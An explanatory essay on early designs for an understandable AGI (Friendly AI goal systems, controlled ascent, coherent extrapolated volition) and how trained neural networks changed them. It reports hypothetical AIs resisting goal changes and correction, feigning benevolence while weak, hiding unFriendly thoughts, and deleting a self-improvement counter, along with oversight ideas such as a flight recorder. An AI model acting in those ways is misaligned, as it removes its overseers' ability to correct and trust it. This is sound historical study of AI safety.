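# Early hopes for an AGI its builders would understand, and what deep learning did to them

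## Two ways to build an AI: writing it and training it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. From about 2000, a few researchers who worried about what such a machine might do planned for an AGI whose goals and reasoning its programmers would write themselves and therefore understand. Some hoped to prove that it would stay safe. The strongest systems of 2026 are instead neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure rather than written by programmers.

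Much of the early planning took place at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's website, Yudkowsky realised within three years of founding it that giving such an AI human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research turned to that problem. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, worked on it outside the institute. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, led the institute's later research.

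The early plans for AGI, and the later arguments about trained networks, depend on the difference between two ways of making software. In a designed AI, people write the goals, the knowledge and the methods of reasoning, and know how these work. For a trained network, people write a training procedure and choose the data, and running the procedure on that data produces whatever goals, knowledge and methods of reasoning the network has.

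### A loan decision written by hand

Designed AI comes in several families. A logic-based system holds its knowledge as statements with exact meanings, which people usually code by hand, as MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) explains. Given "anyone who has missed two payments is a bad risk" and "Smith has missed two payments", it derives that Smith is a bad risk. A search program works out where each possible action leads and picks the one with the best result. A Bayesian network is a diagram of named quantities, such as income, job loss and default, with arrows between them and a table of probabilities for each quantity.

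A decision tree is simpler than any of these. Suppose a bank has to approve or refuse small loans, and a loan officer writes down three questions:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If yes, refuse. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the applicant owe more than 40% of a year's income? If no, approve. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Has the applicant held the same job for five years? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

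The knowledge is in the questions, where anyone can find it. If the bank decides that 40% is too strict, a programmer can change it to 50% and know before running the program which applicants the change will affect.

The goal is harder to find. The bank wants borrowers to repay, but the tree contains nothing about repayment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) made this point about a toaster in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. A toaster's purpose exists in its designer's mind but not in the machine, so the toaster may start a fire if someone puts a cloth in it.

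Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a different case, because its program does contain a goal. Its programmers did not play chess as well as it did, so they could not predict its moves. But they could be confident that the moves would steer the game towards winning positions, because the search looked for such positions. If they had reversed the test for a won position, the same search would have steered the game towards a loss. The early AGI planners had this sort of goal in mind, one with a definite place in the program where a person can inspect it and, if necessary, correct it.

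### The same decision as a trained network

Now code the three facts as numbers, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Call them L (late payment), D (heavy debt) and J (steady job). A very small neural network turns them into two intermediate values, A and B, and then into a score:

A = max(0, 1.7L + 0.9D − 0.8J + 0.1)

B = max(0, 0.6L − 0.5D + 0.7J + 0.3)

Score = −1.4A + 0.5B + 0.4

If the score is above zero, the bank approves the loan. The eleven numbers in these formulas are the network's weights. There are only eight possible applicants, and the network treats all eight as the tree does:

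| Late payment | Heavy debt | Steady job | Tree | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | 0.41 |
| no | no | yes | approve | 0.90 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | −1.00 |
| no | yes | yes | approve | 0.37 |
| yes | no | no | refuse | −1.67 |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | −0.20 |
| yes | yes | no | refuse | −3.18 |
| yes | yes | yes | refuse | −1.71 |

These weights are an illustration, with short decimals to keep the arithmetic easy. In practice weights come from training, which begins with random numbers and a stack of past cases with known right answers, say +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". The *loss* measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared difference between score and right answer. *Gradient descent* then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction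 that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

For the applicant with heavy debt and a steady job, A is 0.2, B is 0.5 and the score is 0.37. The right answer is 1, so the loss is (0.37 − 1)², or about 0.40. The weight that multiplies B is now 0.5, and the slope of the loss for that weight is 2 × (0.37 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.63. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.063 to 0.563, which raises the score to about 0.40 and lowers the loss to about 0.36. Real training adjusts all the weights at once and repeats the step over a great many examples.

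So the goal, or the nearest thing to it, is in the loss, which is part of the training program. The finished network runs without it. The weights hold whatever lowered the loss on the training examples, which may or may not be what the bank wanted. For example, the network narrowly refuses the applicant with a late payment, little debt and a steady job, with a score of −0.20. If the bank's records had included no one like that, nothing in the training would have kept the score below zero.

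The bank's policy on late payments is spread across several weights. In B, a late payment counts in the applicant's favour (it adds 0.3 to the score), and A more than cancels this. It is also hard to see what to change by hand. Raising the last constant from 0.4 to 0.65 would accept the applicant who scores −0.20 and leave the other seven decisions unchanged, but a programmer finds this out by recalculating the table. Nobody can draw up such a table for a network with billions of weights and endless possible inputs, and engineers who want different behaviour mostly train the network further.

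Both kinds of system can learn from data, since a program can also learn a decision tree or a Bayesian network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns down black applicants even though the bank has kept race out of the data. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a learned tree or Bayesian network, its parts still have names, and an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor districts.

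Engineers can also keep some named parts in a system made of networks. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) describes a self-driving car in which one module detects vehicles by camera, another detects them by radar, a third combines the two results, and others find the lanes or make driving decisions. Each module may be a network, but people chose the meaning of what it passes to the others. The alternative is end-to-end learning, which *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines as gradient-based training of the system as a whole. With this method, nobody has to supply right answers for the intermediate steps, but those steps need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

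People who build large language models often use gardening to describe them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without any idea how it works. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that looking inside a model reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

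### Readable, understood, provable

People who call an AI system "transparent" may mean that a person can read its parts (*readable*), that someone knows why its method works (*understood*), or that someone can prove what it will do (*provable*). A system can have one of these properties without the others.

The loan tree is readable, and if the officer who wrote it can defend each question, it is also understood. If a program had fitted the same tree to old records, every question would still be in plain English, but nobody might know why five years in a job is the right cut-off. Lipton (2016) recounts a similar medical case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatics did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor could easily read "asthma lowers the risk",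 but a hospital that used this rule to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept asthmatics' risk low.

The little network is hard to read, but we can still prove some facts about it. The table covers every possible applicant, so it proves that the network never approves anyone with a late payment, even if we don't understand A or B. We have no proof that approved borrowers will repay, for either the network or the tree. For larger programs, engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. According to MIRI's survey, they have applied it to all or part of flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers. The computer scientist John Fox, quoted in the same survey, points out that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the hazards.

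In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) hoped for strong guarantees about what an AGI is trying to do, though not about how things turn out. They used Deep Blue as an example. People understood how the program worked, but inspecting it could not prove that it would beat Kasparov. Inspection might still show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

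In modern AI, the senses split in another way, because engineers understand gradient descent but cannot read the network it produces. The whole rule fits on the one line above, and calculus explains why a small enough step lowers the loss. Someone who insists that engineers know exactly how AI works and someone who replies that nobody does may both be right, the first about the procedure and the second about the network. Understanding of the procedure is also incomplete. For simple linear models, Lipton notes, one can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Researchers understand each step, but they understand much less about why a long run of steps should produce a network that handles new cases.

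Lipton distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its parts, and of the training algorithm. The first two fall under "readable" here, and the third mostly under "understood". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these three headings, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them. The limit is needed because readability depends on a model's size as well as its kind. Lipton points out that a very deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

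### Why a slightly wrong goal looked dangerous

A mistake in the loan program costs the bank some money until somebody notices and fixes it. The early writers on AGI thought that a mistake in the goal of a much more capable system might never get fixed.

Their argument starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would be better still, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) might take days rather than years. The resulting superintelligence could be powerful enough to achieve almost any goal it had and to block anyone who tried to stop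 it.

A superintelligence would not necessarily have sensible goals. In Bostrom's famous example, well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system and produce a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom also worried about subtler errors, which could produce a world that looks desirable by present standards but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Even a "slightly wrong" goal could therefore be serious, because it may capture most of what people care about and still leave out something they cannot do without.

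An AI could threaten people without malice because, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues put it, human survival takes energy and materials, and the AI may have other uses for them. The same writers added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, so that its makers wouldn't destroy it. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that safety would depend on verifying what the system is trying to do, because no one can check its behaviour in every situation.

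The same reasoning gave them grounds for hope. In a favorite example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want people killed. An AI with the right goal would likewise preserve that goal as it rewrote itself. Bostrom noted that this applies to a mind with a definite, clearly identified top goal, which people may well lack, and he took it as a reason to build superintelligence with one. A designed AI has an obvious place to put such a goal, but a trained network has only a loss function, which is used during training and is not part of the finished network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* restates the old worry for trained networks, arguing that an AGI trained like today's models could learn internal goals its makers did not intend, pursue them by seeking power, and appear aligned (pursuing what its makers intend) when it is not.

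Critics have disputed several steps of this argument. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports Paul Christiano's objection that a new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of itself, which counts against a sudden leap. It also reports Ben Garfinkel's comparison with aeroplanes. Most conceivable ways of building one would leave some window open, but nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers select for closed windows. Similarly, we can infer little about the goals careful builders would end up with from the fact that most possible goals are dangerous. That seems right, but engineers can see whether a window is open, so the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that builders can check an AI's goals, or at least catch bad ones while the system is still weak.

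### Outline, 2001 to 2026

- 2001: Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sets out a design for an AI with benevolent goals.
- 2012: Neural networks with many layers begin the run of successes known as the deep learning revolution.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI in January and concentrates on the mathematical foundations of alignment.
- 2018: Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, announces work on an alternative to gradient descent, designed for transparency from the start.
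- 2020: Soares writes that this research push has "largely failed", a verdict that MIRI repeats in its 2024 strategy update.
- 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president says that the model could qualify as AGI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the makers of such systems still do not know exactly how they think.

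## The goal systems designed from 2001 to 2004

An AI that protects its goal from change, as Gandhi would by refusing the murder pill, also protects any mistake in that goal. Yudkowsky spent much of *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute published in June 2001, on this problem. By "Friendly AI" he meant an AI that would keep benefiting people and not harming them even if it became far more intelligent than they are. He thought programmers would almost certainly make errors, so a list of good behaviours would not be enough. He wanted a goal system (the part of an AI that represents what it wants and evaluates actions) that would help the programmers correct it.

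### Goals and subgoals

The design has one top goal, or *supergoal*, which is Friendliness. The AI wants other things, even improvements to its own design, only as *subgoals*, because it predicts that they will lead to the supergoal.

Suppose a worker thinks that going to work has a 95% chance of earning a day's pay, worth 25, and that staying at home is worth 8.94.

- Going to work is worth 0.95 × 25 = 23.75.
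- Its advantage over staying at home is 23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81.
- Finding the car keys has an 83% chance of getting the worker there, so it is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

If the pay drops to 20, going in is worth 19, its advantage shrinks to 10.06, and finding the keys is worth 8.35. Nobody has to revise the value of the keys separately. (The totals are from Yudkowsky's own example, and the commute is only there to give them a meaning.)

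In such a system, new facts correct mistaken subgoals. An AI whose goal is a wet sponge, and which believes that fire makes sponges wet, will choose to set the sponge on fire until it learns that fire doesn't do this. New facts don't correct a supergoal in the same way, because it does not rest on a prediction that could turn out false. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the AI judges any change to its supergoals by the goals it has now. If its programmers want to delete one of its three supergoals, it predicts that its future self would pursue only the other two, so it blocks the change.

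Yudkowsky wrote this up as a series of short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The horrified programmer tries to revise the goal, but the AI refuses because a revision would mean fewer copies. An obvious patch is a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the goal system, but the AI then drops the copies and plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

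### A goal treated as a guess

Yudkowsky's first repair was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its stated goal as a guess about something outside itself, which the programmers know more about than it does. It takes what they type as evidence about that thing, not as a definition of it.

Suppose the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. If it is, the AI expects the programmers to approve it 80% of the time and to condemn it by mistake once in 10,000 times. If it is not, it expects them to condemn it 90% of the time and to approve it by mistake 1% of the time. Otherwise they say nothing. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, this gives:

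| Programmers' response | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| condemn | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from a programmer all but settles the question, and silence counts slightly as consent.

The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to accept changes to its goal. If its description of Friendliness has only a 90% chance of being right, an AI that shut out its programmers would lose the chance to learn from them that the description was wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that is unsure which of two accounts of Friendliness is right chooses correctly 90% of the time if it asks the programmers and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Programmers who had stated the wrong goal could therefore still correct it.

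This works only if the AI distinguishes the goal from the evidence for it. If a designer just attaches numbers to the goals and lets certain signals raise or lower them, the AI may end up pursuing the signals. Yudkowsky warned that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." He described in detail how the right kind of AI would think, but not a program that would make it think that way. The repair also depends on the AI trusting its programmers. Its belief that they are reliable comes from them, so if it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might have grounds to reject nearly everything they had told it.

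### Learning the programmers' reasons

Programmers can also be wrong even when they say exactly what they mean, and *shaper/anchor semantics* deals with this case. A "shaper" is anything that shapes a person's moral judgements, such as a principle or a habit of thought. The AI is supposed to learn the shapers as well as the judgements, so that it can tell when a judgement is wrong.

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer from one party tells a traffic AI to send cars to the left. If the AI has worked out that the programmer wants this in order to reduce accidents, it can keep that goal and check whether driving on the left serves it. If it doesn't, the AI sends the cars to the right.

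An "anchor" marks a judgement whose reasons the programmers cannot fully give. If they forbid something and defend the ban with a bad argument, an ordinary reasoner that refuted the argument would drop the ban. An AI that treats the ban as an anchor would consider that there may be a good reason nobody has stated, and look for it.

Yudkowsky hoped that these methods would make it matter less who built the AI. When people justify themselves to others, they appeal to reasons that others share, so two AIs that learned the reasons of two different people should end up with more similar moralities than the people had. This depends on human moralities having enough in common beneath their differences, and he argued from evolutionary psychology that they do.

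### Correcting the design itself

The programmers might also have designed the goal system badly, including its shapers and anchors. With *causal validity semantics*, the AI regards its own code as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, and anything that interfered with their intention as an error.

Yudkowsky compared this to typing the word "friendly". If a stray "q" lands after "fr", the typist deletes it because it was not part of the plan. The AI should treat a bug in its code, a bit flipped by radiation, or a goal system that does not do what its designers intended in the same way. If the designers decided that causal validity semantics had itself been a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and replace it.

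The underlying rule is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. But every chain of causes goes back to events with no validity, such as the chemistry of the Earth before life, so the rule seems to undermine every goal. Yudkowsky replied that a rule which invalidates everything also invalidates itself, but he admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

A year later, in *Re*, a reply to questions on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote an example he thought the book should have included. In it, a programmer discusses the mommy-and-daddy stories with an AI called Aileen and explains that when programmers are horrified by what their AI is about to do, they have probably left something out of its design. This is only a rule of thumb, because selfish programmers might be horrified if their AI reasoned its way to altruism.

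Aileen objects that the AIs in the stories went wrong because of the foundations of their reasoning, and that in the same position its own foundations would override this advice and make it think it was right. The programmer first suggests that Aileen always allow some chance that any statement is false. Aileen replies that this helps only a little, since general doubt does not favour the programmers. The programmer then points out that Aileen can probably recover from going along with mistaken programmers, but not from defying programmers who are right. An AI that can see their mistake will probably still see it after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this, and infers that if the programmers start contradicting what they once taught it about recognising mistakes, they are more likely to be the ones who are wrong.

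Aileen makes the best point in the dialogue, objecting that telling an AI to defer is not enough if its deeper reasoning will overrule the instruction when it matters. The answer is sensible, but Aileen's agreement is little evidence for it, because Yudkowsky wrote Aileen's lines. In the same post he tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that if he could imagine something going wrong, the AI should be able to recognise it as wrong. He had no working system to test this on.

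### Controlled ascent

Learning why people make the moral judgements they do takes a lot of intelligence. Yudkowsky worried that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours, might become possible before the AI was good at this. The timing would depend on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its code, not on how much it knew about Friendliness. So he proposed a *controlled ascent*, in which the AI stops improving itself until its programmers have caught up.

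In a primitive system this takes only a counter. The count goes up whenever the system improves itself, for instance by finding a better rule of thumb, and the programmers press a button from time to time to confirm that they have looked it over. If 1,000 improvements is a normal day's work, the thresholds for unwatched improvements are:

- **10,000:** the system may send the programmers an early warning.
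- **50,000:** it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
- **51,000:** it saves its state and shuts down. The margin of 1,000 allows for automatic learning that continues after the system has stopped trying to improve itself.
- **51,050:** in a somewhat more advanced AI, where the earlier steps are subgoals, a separate piece of code forces the shutdown if the AI has not carried it out.

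The system checks the count after every improvement because a lot could happen in an hour. At the normal rate, the count would rise by only 14,000 if the programmers took a two-week holiday.

An AI that can read its own code might find the counter and delete it as a bug, so a more mature AI needs a reason to stop. Yudkowsky's reason was that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make the AI less Friendly. In his illustrative numbers, the value of further improvement falls from +1,000 to −100 after 50,000 unsupervised improvements, and to −10,000 after 51,000.

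He admitted that the counter measures the number of improvements, not their quality. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence in fewer than 50,000 steps. But he thought any self-improving program should have one because it was so easy to add. In his view, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by running Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, without such a safeguard.

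### What the mechanisms need from the AI

Each mechanism makes demands on the AI that is to use it:

- External reference semantics needs goals that the AI stores explicitly, with probabilities that it can revise, and a belief that the programmers usually know what the goals should be.
- Shaper/anchor semantics needs a model of how the programmers think and enough intelligence to follow moral arguments.
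- Causal validity semantics needs an AI that knows it has source code, knows where the code came from, and can consider whether its goal system has the wrong structure.
- Controlled ascent needs improvements that a program can count. In a mature AI, it also needs a subgoal of slowing down, with a reason attached.

For most of this, the goals have to be stored where the AI can find, edit and reason about them. Yudkowsky advised AI projects to "prefer the declarative to the procedural", which means storing a goal as a statement the AI can examine instead of as behavior built into its code. The loan network's weights contain no such statement, so there is nothing to attach a probability to.

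His diagrams show each goal as a box, but he warned readers that a box might stand for "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences" rather than a single labelled item.

### Planning for a mind that nobody can read

Yudkowsky did not assume that the programmers would be able to read the AI's thoughts. He listed his assumptions in two tables, distinguishing those that were "conservative" for Friendly AI from those that were not. He meant "conservative" in the engineer's sense. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue might assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer who builds the bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks.

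In the first table, the conservative assumptions are that the AI changes itself rapidly and without human help, that it can begin doing so before it has general intelligence, and that it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. Its Friendliness must survive drastic changes in how it thinks. It has advanced nanotechnology of its own, so it does not need human cooperation, and the programmers cannot afford a single irrecoverable mistake. The second table covers the AI's hardware, its mind and its makers:

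| Not conservative | Conservative |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software are reliable. | Hardware makes errors, or software has bugs. |
| The AI runs on serial hardware or on identical processors working in parallel. | It runs on irregular parallel hardware, reprogrammable chips or untrusted machines across the Internet. |
| Humans can observe the AI's cognition and know definitely that it is Friendly. | Its cognition is opaque, and it could probably hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried. |
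| Training persists, and the AI has mental inertia and "self-opaque neural nets". It lacks the skill to rewrite its goal system fully or resist modification, so programmers can change procedures without justifying the changes to it. | The AI understands its goal system and can manipulate it at will. Changes last through self-improvement only if its beliefs about the goal system reflect them. |
| There is a single AI. | There are many AIs with different goals, perhaps with a society or evolution. |
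| If there are many, a major unFriendly act needs a majority vote among them. | If there are many, one unFriendly AI among millions can do severe damage. |
| The programmers have completely understood the problem. | The programmers make fundamental philosophical errors. |

So designers should not rely on humans being able to observe the AI's mind, and should plan for an opaque one. Yudkowsky also thought it unwise to rely on neural networks being "self-opaque", meaning that the AI cannot read its own networks. This would be convenient for the programmers, who could retrain an AI that was unable to rewrite its goals. But he expected that an AI that kept improving itself would eventually understand its goal system and might undo a change for which it saw no reason.

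One of his precautions against a deceptive AI was a "flight recorder". If the hardware is fully predictable and the programmers record every input with its exact timing, they can later reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. They could then search for the moment when the AI decided to hide its intentions, using better tools and taking as long as they liked. They would have to start recording early, before the AI could pass on neural networks or other material that people cannot read. A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used since it was first run, and the programmers would have to write the analysis tools without the AI's help.

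A less demanding version would have the AI write a readable summary of its thoughts to a record it could not alter. According to Yudkowsky, this would work only if the wish to deceive were visible in the summary, a person could recognise it, and the AI recorded it before acting on it. Both versions assume that, with enough effort, people will find recognisable thoughts in a mind, though it may be hard to read.

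### A mind built in levels

*Creating Friendly AI* is about goals and leaves most of the intelligence to other work. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described how people might build the rest of the mind. He divided it into five levels, each building on the one before: code, sensory modalities (systems like vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The designers would plan specialised parts to work together, and even a crude version would have some general intelligence, which it could use to build more.

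He blamed the failures of earlier AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that would explain intelligence as an equation explains motion. He was scathing about systems that store knowledge as a web of named symbols. He argued that if someone renamed all the symbols at random, nobody could work out which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". He compared such systems to an expert system for arithmetic, built by engineers who do not know how addition works and so list facts such as "two and two make four". They would need about eighteen billion billion entries to cover the numbers that an ordinary 32-bit processor handles, because they are missing the level below, where simple rules combine the digits.

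Yudkowsky was just as critical of neural networks. Early enthusiasts had advertised them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain, but he thought an earthworm's brain would have been a better comparison, though still too generous. He granted that people could train them on many kinds of problem, but did not think this amounted to general intelligence. That judgement has held up poorly, since the strongest systems of 2026 are trained networks.

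His own alternative was far from a working program. He asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb, and described how his own mind had turned the flat triangle into a pyramid and then rounded the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. A program would need concepts that could combine like this and be learned from experience. He listed both among the requirements for a theory of concepts, and thought that meeting all the requirements together would be much harder than meeting each alone.

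On this account, Yudkowsky was planning a Friendly AI that would be more understood than readable, in the senses used earlier. He had already said in the 2001 book that programmers would write only the sensory level in code, and that the AI would form or fill out its concepts through experience. Its concept of Friendliness would therefore be at least partly learned. The designers would understand how the AI formed concepts, but they could not expect to open a file and read what "Friendliness" had come to mean.

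### Coherent extrapolated volition

By May 2004 the plan had changed again. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. He called the first, keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", though MIRI's researchers later spent years on proofs about it. The second, choosing something good for the AI to do, was harder. The hardest was finding a framework for the goal that would not automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

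Most of the essay is about the choice of goal. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He introduced the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. As in external reference semantics, the request is only evidence of what Fred wants, but the essay adds an account of what the request is evidence for.

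The idea becomes much harder when applied to all of humanity. Yudkowsky named three problems an extrapolation could have: it may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or end up so far from a person's present views that they could not understand it ("distance"). He wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If the extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, he thought a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

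He described the extrapolation itself only as "something complicated". He pointed out that one could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. He did not think anyone could write the extrapolation as an ordinary program, so the designers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. He expected his ideas to change quickly. He joked that the essay should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and a later note says the insight took two days.

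### No guarantee, and no design

Other AGI designers doubted that any goal system could be guaranteed Friendly. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, concluded that a provably or otherwise guaranteed Friendly AI "is not achievable", though they would have loved to be wrong. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and philosophers have long failed to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, for which physics has no complete theory.

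The last point is mainly an objection to proving that things will turn out well. A proof about what the AI is trying to do, which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had hoped for in 2010, might require much less physics, but it would still require the definition. Goertzel and Pitt therefore aimed to improve the odds of a good outcome. Two of their nine suggestions resemble parts of the 2001 design: a stable hierarchy of goals, and slow early self-improvement with much human involvement. They also wanted to teach AGIs ethics through rich interaction with people, and to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before people who cared less about ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

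Yudkowsky had given up on the 2001 design by 2006. Deep neural networks began their run of successes only in 2012, so deep learning did not end this design. During a dispute about reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely had not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re*, an email dated 12 June 2006, that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a derivation of the value of information, which was standard anyway. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held, and added, "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right." He did not go through the proposals or explain where each had failed.

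## The expectation that understanding would come before AGI

Yudkowsky gave up the 2001 design within five years, but he kept the forecast behind it. He expected that people would have to learn a good deal about how reasoning works before they could build an AGI, and that what they learned would also help them make it safe. A team that knew why its AI reached its conclusions would know where in the system the AI's goal was and how it affected the rest.

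He explained the connection in a December 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Alchemists memorised what they could do with acids and complained that it was hard to make the Philosopher's Stone. Once scientists understood atoms and molecules, the work became much easier, and they knew better what they could and couldn't do.

But Yudkowsky did not think understanding was strictly necessary. He had argued in 2001 that enough computing power could replace it, and that this would be bad for safety.

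### Skill and computing power

How much computing power does it take to build an AI? In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew, and that it probably depended on how smart the researchers were. He then turned this around. How smart the researchers have to be depends on how much computing power they have. The rest of his argument has four steps:

1. Computing power keeps growing. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and the figure doubled every couple of years. The power available to a research project, which can use many chips at once, grew faster.
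2. The skill needed to build an AI therefore keeps falling. Other writers pictured a rising line of computing power that would one day reach the level of the human brain. Yudkowsky pictured a falling line, still far above human intelligence, with a row of peaks below it for the best AI projects. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak.
3. The skill needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness stays the same. The difficulty is in the architecture, the content and the depth of understanding, and a faster computer does not obviously help with any of these.
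4. A falling line eventually crosses a level one. After that, people who are not good enough to make an AI Friendly can still build one.

| Computing power | Skill needed to build an AI | Skill needed for a theory of Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 level | beyond any existing project | high, but lower than for AI |
| Just enough for the best researchers | that of the best project | unchanged, and "hopefully" still lower than for AI |
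| Plentiful | well below that needed for Friendliness | unchanged |
| Vast | that of any good hacker | unchanged |
| A thousand brains' worth in one machine, or a million across a network | perhaps none, because an AI could appear by accident | unchanged |

The second row matters most, and it is qualified with "hopefully". The argument shows that the lines will cross if computing power keeps growing, but not that the first AI will arrive before they do. If the lines cross first, even the best project will be able to build an AI that it cannot make safe.

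Yudkowsky concluded that waiting would not make Friendliness any easier, so the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after AI first became possible. He also opposed putting a review board in charge, because he expected the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects and trusted them more than a committee. His argument depends on talent mattering more than funding. If funding mattered more, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

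### The cost of safety

A theory of Friendliness might take great insight to invent but little work to apply. Yudkowsky expected even a project racing towards superintelligence to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If the rest takes 100,000 hours, Friendliness adds at most 10,000, and a rival that ignores it saves at most about 9% of the work. Differences in funding or talent would probably matter more.

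Yudkowsky made an exception for projects with so much computing power that *directed evolution* works as well as design. In directed evolution, a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps the ones that score best on some test, and repeats. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would be somewhat harder to achieve this way. It would also become the largest part of the programmers' work, because the computer would do most of the rest. To use invented numbers, if setting up the evolution takes programmers only 1,000 hours and Friendliness still takes 10,000, a project that skips Friendliness needs 1,000 hours instead of 11,000 and would finish first. He wrote that humanity might get through this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

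With gradient descent, as with directed evolution, programmers choose a test and let the computer search for something that does well on it. The exception therefore describes modern AI development better than the main forecast does, although gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying out variants.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

In 2007 Yudkowsky did not think neural networks were the likely way to reach AGI. In a blog post, he complained that people outside the field always suggested them when asked for a revolutionary idea in AI. People had been suggesting them for three decades, he wrote, and there was still no general intelligence.

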